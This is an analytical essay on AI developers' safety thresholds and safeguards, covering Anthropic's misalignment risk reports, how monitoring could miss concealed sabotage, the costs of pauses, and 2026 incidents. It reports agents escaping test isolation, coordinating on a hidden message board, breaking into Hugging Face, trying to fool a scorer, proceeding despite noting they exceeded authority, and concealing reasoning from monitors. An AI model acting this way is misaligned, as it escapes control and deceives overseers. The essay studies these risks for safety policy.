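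For each kind, the calculation is:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", as the table shows.

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
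| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

Multiplying small terms gives a very small total, but that total is reliable only if the estimates are right. The terms also depend on each other. As thezvi points out, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown must have got past the company's checks, so those checks are a poor reason to expect that someone would stop the harm. The same critic doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer, since a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it.

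Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. In August it raised the rating to "low" as a precaution, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after it and others disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and repeated this reason in a later system card.

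The new rating is hard to interpret because nobody has defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". Still, thezvi argues that "very low" was not defensible. Anthropic separately rates the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. The total must therefore be at least "low", and thezvi would lean towards "medium".

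The capability tests were inconclusive, and Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of them. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Why lasting harm needs concealment

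The main reply to the insider argument is that the harmful act must also go undetected. The engineer's change to the scoring rule matters only if it stays in place until the company acts on the false result. A model that tampers with its successor must also hide what it did from the people who test the successor. The tampering might take only ordinary skill, but hiding it for months could take far more.

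Models are at a disadvantage compared with human insiders. A company can log everything its model writes, including much of its reasoning, but it can't do this with an employee. An employee can also remember past lies and keep later statements consistent with them, while a model often starts a new task with no memory of the previous one.

Anthropic's case in August therefore starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Its evidence is that models do badly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

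If Anthropic is right, its present models probably can't do serious insider harm, because they are poor at concealment. Autonomy and research tests barely measure that skill. A model could become good at concealment without becoming much better at research, and an autonomy or research threshold would give no warning. Of the thresholds now in use, Google's for stealth and situational awareness comes closest to measuring concealment.

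Some harms are also much easier to conceal than others. If a flaw looks like an ordinary bug, the person who fixes it may not suspect the model. Withheld effort leaves no evidence except disappointing work. Anthropic thinks that deliberate withholding would come to light over time. The blogger thezvi agrees, but not about a model that simply lacks motivation for the work, and doubts that the effect is yet large enough to matter.

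Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe through tampering, and that the company needs to notice only one attempt. As a made-up example, if monitoring catches 5% of attempts and a model makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

But attempts by the same model are not independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the monitoring cannot recognise this kind of tampering at all, and that otherwise it catches 10% of attempts. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts falls to about 50%, and more attempts would hardly raise it. Anthropic's argument is therefore only as strong as its reasons for thinking that the monitoring can recognise such tampering. According to thezvi, the tampering that matters would also have to look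 different from the misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate.

### How far the case rests on not having seen anything

Anthropic's case has come to depend less on what its models can't do. In 2025, its first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than "tens of minutes" of independent work, and METR agreed. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. In April, Anthropic raised this to "hours or days" for Mythos Preview. The order of the claims also changed. In METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, the first claim listed is that models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.

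Claims about a model's goals rely much more than claims about its abilities on looking for signs of bad goals and finding none. Finding none is good evidence only if the signs would have been visible.

METR already had doubts about this in 2025. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but thought the model could in theory be doing much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. Training might have taught the model to keep quiet about a bad goal without ever planning the deception in writing. METR also thought Opus 4 might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would make its good behaviour in those tests less informative. It considered all this unlikely for such a limited model.

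Anthropic discovered through one of METR's questions that it didn't fully know how it had trained the model. It first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of abandoning it. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

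METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. It also questioned the value of an experiment in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the experiment gave little idea of whether the auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

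METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It wrote that several of the supporting claims were weak without further work, and that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

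That last piece of evidence looks weaker now. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, before METR's review. Anthropic discovered this only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. METR's statement remains true, because the incident happened during a test and was a lesser harm. But everyone would have wanted to know about the incident, and it went undetected for seven months.

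Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence of absence, but only for incidents of this kind. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, which would not reveal a skewed experiment or poisoned training data.

Routine monitoring looks for a wider range of behaviour but is also imperfect. According to thezvi's summary of the August report, a second filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in October Anthropic told prospective investors that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings,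 so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic has missed anything, but it does confirm that the monitoring is incomplete.

A more troubling possibility is a model that avoids misbehaving until it is likely to succeed. Anthropic conceded in April that such a model might do nothing wrong for many months after release, and that its good record would not be enough evidence of alignment. Anthropic argues that earlier models with the same inclinations would have been worse at hiding them and so would have revealed them. This is reasonable if each model closely resembles the last, but Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases.

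METR has since reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but could not look for incidents Anthropic had missed.

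## The case that they burden capable models that show no misalignment

If a model with an employee's skill and access can do the kind of harm an insider could, developers could lower their thresholds to that level. They would then have to apply strong safeguards to almost every model worth using, because a model that can repair training software can also damage it, and the ability to work alone for hours is much of what customers pay for.

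Someone can object to these thresholds and still think misalignment is real. Suppose a developer trains ten equally capable models, and one of them tends to deceive its supervisors. All ten reach the threshold, so the developer pays for safeguards on all ten because of one model. Customers wait longer for the other nine, and the company's own researchers have to work without them or with restricted versions.

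Restricting capable models also takes tools away from safety researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier, according to Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper. Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because much safety research is writing software and running experiments. If he is right, restricting a capable model slows the research that might show the restrictions to be unnecessary.

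The frameworks make some allowance for good behaviour, because a developer can use evidence of it to argue that a model is safe. But the developer still has to gather the evidence and write the argument, and some safeguards apply however well the model behaves.

### What developers have asked for

The table lists the main safeguards that developers have attached to thresholds or recommended to the industry. The last column is a judgement based on what each safeguard protects against.

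| Safeguard | Who has called for it | Would evidence of good behaviour lighten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security against state attackers | Anthropic, as a requirement in 2025 and now as a recommendation to the industry | No, because thieves could retrain a stolen model |
| Written case on misalignment | Anthropic, as a requirement in 2025 and now as a recommendation | Yes, it can form part of the case |
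| Monitoring | Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development; OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools | Partly, but monitoring also supplies the evidence |
| Restricted internal use | Anthropic recommends code review, limits on models' access, and controls that bind even the chief executive | Partly |
| Pause | OpenAI, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | Only if those safeguards rely on good behaviour |

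Security that can withstand state attackers is probably among the most burdensome of these safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much effort even the weaker ASL-3 protections had taken. He also said that RAND's top security level was not currently possible. But the objection applies least to this safeguard, because thieves would want a well-behaved model as much as a badly behaved one.

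The objection does apply when a developer requires security against the wrong threat. Anthropic did this when it required ASL-3 security at a threshold where the main danger was sabotage from within.

### What the safeguards have cost so far

The best-documented burdens are OpenAI's. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

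Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules took substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to safer computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests the pause had interrupted some of it. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements.

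The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applies only to the monitored work, so The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If that work used 30% of a company's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, and expected lower profit margins and longer waits for new models instead.

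In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. By November, OpenAI was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

No autonomy threshold triggered any of these measures. Fortune (2026) reports two separate causes for OpenAI's measures in August. OpenAI paused training because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it tightened internal security further because of early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The costs therefore show how expensive safeguards can be, but they don't show that autonomy thresholds burden harmless models. The two training pauses weren't false alarms either, since models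 had misbehaved.

Astra fits the complaint better. It had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI restricted it because the company could not rule out that its hacking ability was Critical. But OpenAI later confirmed that rating, and being able to break into well-defended systems is more directly dangerous than being able to finish long tasks. Nobody appears to have published the cost of triggering an autonomy threshold. The nearest example is Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, whose cost was probably mostly staff time.

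### When the safeguards pay for themselves

Costs alone don't settle whether a threshold is too strict. A simple comparison helps, using numbers invented for illustration. Safeguards pay for themselves on average when:

chance that a triggered model is dangerous × share of the harm that safeguards avert × size of the harm > cost of the safeguards

Suppose that 1% of the models that reach a threshold are dangerous, and that safeguards avert half the harm those models would do. On average, safeguarding a model then averts 0.5% of the harm a dangerous model would do, so the safeguards are worth their cost only if that harm is more than 200 times the cost per model. If safeguards cost $100 million per model, that harm would have to exceed $20 billion.

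| What changes | Models that are dangerous | Harm averted | Harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 50% | 200 times the cost |
| More models are dangerous | 10% | 50% | 20 times |
| Fewer models are dangerous | 0.1% | 50% | 2,000 times |
| Safeguards work better | 1% | 90% | 111 times |
| Safeguards work badly | 1% | 10% | 1,000 times |
| Safeguards cost half as much | 1% | 50% | 100 times the original cost |

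Even perfect safeguards would only reduce the figure from 200 to 100. The share of models that are dangerous matters much more, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of 100. Someone who thinks one model in ten would sabotage its developer should want a very different threshold from someone who thinks one in a thousand would, even if they agree about everything else.

The cost per model also depends on how often a developer can reuse a safeguard. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards beyond those built for earlier models. If ten models share a monitoring system, each bears a tenth of the cost of building it, and the harm needs to be only 20 times the original building cost to justify the system. Pauses can't be shared this way, because each one delays a different model.

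In the starting example, safeguards costing $100 million would easily be worthwhile against harm that OpenAI calls severe, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but not against a break-in that cost another company $50 million. Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely falls between these cases. If a model's tampering raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and the safeguards would be worthwhile. But nobody can measure how much the tampering raises that chance, and whether the safeguards are worthwhile depends on it.

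### A formal model of delay and safety spending

The example treats the effect of safeguards as a single number. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models part of what determines that number, which is how much safety research a company does and what it gives up to do it. The company starts by devoting 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to making models more capable and 5% to safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which Gan attributes to misalignment. Each month of using a model and each gain in capability add some risk of it, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk.

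The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the risk accumulated over the whole period. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from a model that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe over those months is 75% in one scenario, so H is about 1.39. If the company moves some computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, the chance falls to 51% and H to about 0.71. The same change lowers the chance from 25% to 14% in a second scenario. The extra research removes roughly half the accumulated risk in both scenarios, and customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of average service.

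By the rule used above, this is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be worse than losing about 9 months of service in the first scenario, or about 19 months in the second. If the research also halved a risk of 1%, the break-even loss would be about 35 years of service. Most people would surely consider a permanent loss of human control worse than that, so the model supports safety research even when the risk is fairly small.

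Moving computing power from customers to safety research also addresses part of the complaint about delay, because it doesn't postpone any gain in capability. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also slowed research reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. On these assumptions, a developer could get most of the safety benefit without a pause.

This result changes if a company already uses more than about 64% of its computing power for research. Taking more computing power from research then harms customers less than taking more from customers. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

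Slowing down helps only if safety researchers make good use of the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too risky, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. That would take 17.2 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, and the regulator has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

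Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If a pause yields little safety knowledge, existing models just stay in use for longer, so part of the risk continues and the next advance is nearly as dangerous as before.

Gan's risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and are judgements, not measurements. In Gan's model, every AI system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and there are no well-behaved systems that tests could identify. The model can therefore help a company decide how much to spend on safety research, but not whether it could safely exempt some systems.

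### Pausing alone

A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which could increase the total risk. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

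This can change the result of the example above. Safeguards that avert half the harm from a 1% danger reduce the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. If a pause also made an equally large disaster at a rival company a quarter of a point more likely, the harm would have to be 400 times the cost to justify the pause. If it made that disaster half a point more likely, the pause would not be worthwhile however large the harm.

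How quickly a rival would take the lead is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while a competitor six months behind continues, and the competitor overtakes it after about 12 months. But that catch-up time is an assumption of the model, so the result adds little evidence. OpenAI's stoppages of two weeks and 11 days would use up only a small part of a six-month lead, although leads between competing companies may be smaller than that.

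The nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that pausing will put a developer further behind its competitors as AI research is automated. Today, a developer that pauses for a month lets its competitors gain about a month. A competitor with fully automated research might make several months' progress in the same time. This makes a late pause harder to justify, but it is also a reason to set the threshold early, because a developer that builds its safeguards before research is automated would need a shorter pause later, or none.

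Anthropic responds to the problem by making most of its stronger commitments depend on what other developers do. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions set a high standard that Anthropic could lower. Since February 2026, the policy has started from a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if it has a clear lead or if its competitors take strong precautions.

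Under the second condition, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it does. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay its models.

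Both commitments to delay apply only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold. A model that crosses only the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings requires Risk Reports but no committed delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to doing so. By dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic has therefore already removed the heaviest burden the objection describes from every model below the automated research threshold.

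If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, as well as its executives. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, and still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

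Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions if it meets four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, give public notice, and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. 80,000 Hours summarizes it as OpenAI saying that it might have to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out these conditions.

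These conditions would be hard to meet for misalignment, because much of the danger arises while a company uses its own models internally, where a competitor can't easily confirm what is happening.

The clause also fits misuse much better than misalignment. If a rival's unprotected model already helps terrorists build a weapon, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to help them. But if a rival's model is sabotaging that rival's safety research, OpenAI's model is no less dangerous to OpenAI, and relaxing its safeguards would increase the total risk. With misalignment, a careful developer can still argue that it would lose its lead, but not that its safeguards have become pointless.

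### What a clean record is worth

A model may show no misalignment because testers have failed to detect it, though critics of strict thresholds often assume that a developer can tell which models are harmless. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone would read it. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, and the harm would have to be about 940 times the cost of the safeguards to justify them. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, and the harm would have to be about 240 times the cost. A good record can justify much lighter safeguards, but only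 if the developer has reason to believe that the test works.

Developers can also avoid some of the burden by applying safeguards in stages. Suppose the full set costs $100 million and averts half the harm from a dangerous model, while a basic set costs $10 million and averts 30%. If 1% of models are dangerous, the basic set is worth its cost once that harm exceeds about $3.3 billion. The remaining safeguards cost another $90 million and avert another 20%, so they are worth adding only above $45 billion. OpenAI does something similar. It requires its new monitoring for all tool-using training runs of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, but keeps its strictest controls for Astra and other cybersecurity work.

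Monitoring also produces evidence that could justify relaxing the other safeguards. If a model completes 100,000 monitored tasks without a detected violation, and the monitoring would catch half of all violations, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 6 in 100,000. This estimate applies only to the kinds of task the model did and the kinds of violation the monitoring can detect, and a clean record doesn't rule out that the model is waiting for a better opportunity. Still, a developer learns much less from a model it isn't running. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI assessed its paused workloads one by one and let some resume, so the restrictions did not have to stay the same for every use.

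Monitoring can provide this evidence only if it is already running when a model misbehaves. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

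## How capable were the models in the 2026 incidents?

The model that OpenAI had underestimated and left unmonitored provides one of the few real cases for judging whether triggers come too late. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. None of these incidents came close to causing serious damage, but they show what the models could do while still below some of the thresholds.

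### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant each agent to work separately from the others and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

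METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated what the agents did and why. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts but did not pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

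Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. Roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) called the unreleased model "even more capable" than Sol, and it later added that it had never intended to release that model.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents running on Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts at other online services. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

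This is far below the deaths or financial losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm. It was probably not serious damage in Anthropic's sense either, since the companies could shut the agents out and replace the stolen credentials. The takeover of the research cluster comes closest, because a model would need similar access to tamper with its developer's research, but OpenAI's summary does not describe any such tampering.

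The behaviour had started by 12 May, when an agent left the first known message for other agents during training. Another agent reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which unintentionally wiped the agents' message board, and resumed the tests. Agents soon built a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert prompted the investigation that connected the attack to OpenAI's models.

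Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI at first thought they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but Greenblatt reports that the agents had already found a way to work out any answer within four hours. However, agents had read about the test online and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so days of work by hundreds of agents did not improve their scores.

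### The breaches by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases among its own tests and found some (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations since April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so agents meant to attack practice targets could reach real ones. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic discovered another intrusion, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

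These incidents seem to have been smaller than the July breach, but they matter because they happened at a second company, which trained its models separately and had a different safety policy.

### Which thresholds had the models reached?

The table gives each model's status at the time. It includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved in the incidents, because the argument over its release in February concerned a safeguard that could have applied in July. It has no column for autonomy because, by July, neither company required safeguards on the basis of replication or task length alone.

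| Case | Model | Cybersecurity | AI research | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: one outside system | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No level that triggers misalignment safeguards | Below entry-level researcher, as Anthropic decided in February | Sabotage report, published in February |
| February: disputed release | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Below High | Monitoring of internal coding work, after the fact |
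| April to July: three organisations | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | No level that triggers misalignment safeguards | Presumably below the automated research threshold | Risk Reports covering misalignment |
| July: Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Below High | Production safeguards off; reasoning monitors not running |
| July: Hugging Face | Internal Model 1 | None announced | None announced | The same as for Sol |

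The entry for Anthropic's three-organisation case is an inference from what the company said in August, when it judged that Model 2, which is stronger than Mythos 5, was still well short of replacing Anthropic's research staff. The entries for Sol come from OpenAI, which treated the model as High in cybersecurity and biology at release.

As far as anyone has announced, none of these models had reached an AI research threshold, so a developer relying on that trigger alone would have had no safeguards in place during any of the incidents. This supports only a limited conclusion, because AI research thresholds are meant to warn of much greater harm than a break-in. But they gave no warning that models would cheat on a large scale, work around restrictions and attack outsiders, and a developer would want to know about those tendencies well before a model could replace its researchers.

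OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold did better, flagging Sol as dangerous before the breach. OpenAI had built safeguards for customers' use of the model but turned them off for the test to measure the most the model could do. Developers use such tests to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and what safeguards it needs, so they run them before some of those safeguards exist. As a result, the model has its full abilities and few restrictions when its developer knows least about it. Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem unless the safeguards also covered testing.

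### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, and the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests.

OpenAI's framework lists protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use among the safeguards for that level, but OpenAI had not put these protections in place to the required standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for five months, but reviewed the records only after the fact. It acknowledged that this could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for the framework's formal report on safeguards.

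OpenAI said these safeguards weren't required for GPT-5.3-Codex because it saw no evidence that the model could carry out long operations alone. It wrote that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in later versions.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a California law, SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violations can cost a company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

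The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework. In the column describing the risks of High cybersecurity ability, OpenAI wrote that such a model, combined with long-range autonomy, could get around the controls on it and undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. In the column listing safeguards, it required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI interprets this requirement as applying only when the model also has long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the text, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

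The critics have the better reading of the text, but there is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's interpretation. The safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed beside it, and that risk requires autonomy. A model that can find a flaw in a monitoring system but loses track of its work after an hour probably can't subvert the company. However, companies often require a precaution before every part of the danger is present, and OpenAI could easily have made autonomy an explicit condition. The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, not in a document published alongside the model.

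A bigger weakness is that OpenAI had no good way to tell whether its condition was met. It wrote in the system card that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. The system card also includes evidence that supports the critics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it continue to make meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

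OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that ability well. If it had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied even under its own interpretation.

### Had the July models crossed the line?

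The July breach revived the dispute. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model behind the breach plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked what had happened to the safeguards. The agents worked for days without human direction, and their attack fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

It is less clear that one agent could have done it. Agents picked up work where others had stopped, so the operation lasted longer than many individual runs. OpenAI's definition concerns what "a model" can do, and tests usually measure one agent at a time. Such a test might have put Internal Model 1 below the threshold even though hundreds of copies working together were above it.

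Critics also argued that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level that halts development. There are two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

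Calvin and Johnston thought the model appeared to qualify. Johnston conceded that the phrase about all severity levels left room for doubt, because the agents might not have shown they could exploit the most severe kinds of flaw. The second route fits the facts better, because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still reply that the target was not well defended, or that the attack was not new enough.

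OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the designation. Its staff planned to review the matter under the framework after they finished investigating. In September, OpenAI gave its first Critical designation to Astra instead.

If the critics are right about Internal Model 1, the threshold was set at a sensible level but triggered late. The model probably gained the ability during training in May or June, and OpenAI discovered this through the breach. A framework that requires safeguards during development needs some way to notice when a model crosses a threshold during development. OpenAI had warning signs in May, but they were signs of misbehaviour, and its framework defined the threshold by ability.

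### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI thinks its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. Its monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning, covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI also created a test of how often a model attacks the computers it is running on during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

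The estimate for monitoring is probably too favourable. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they were meant to detect behaviour it had already studied. New kinds of misbehaviour are much harder to detect. METR and Redwood did not check the estimate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

A 100-fold reduction may also leave a substantial risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that would try to break out from 5% to 0.05%. In a test with 1,200 independent agents, there would still be about a 45% chance that at least one tried. In July, agents passed successful techniques to each other, so one success could affect hundreds of runs.

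Monitoring of this kind relies on models writing down what they are doing. The July agents often did so openly, and some wrote that they were probably exceeding their authority and then went ahead. Models may not stay this open. In November, Business Standard summarised an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving explanations that misled their monitors. The report gives no rates or examples, so it is weak evidence, but it concerns the safeguard OpenAI relies on most.

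### An attempted takeover without the ambition, or learned shortcuts?

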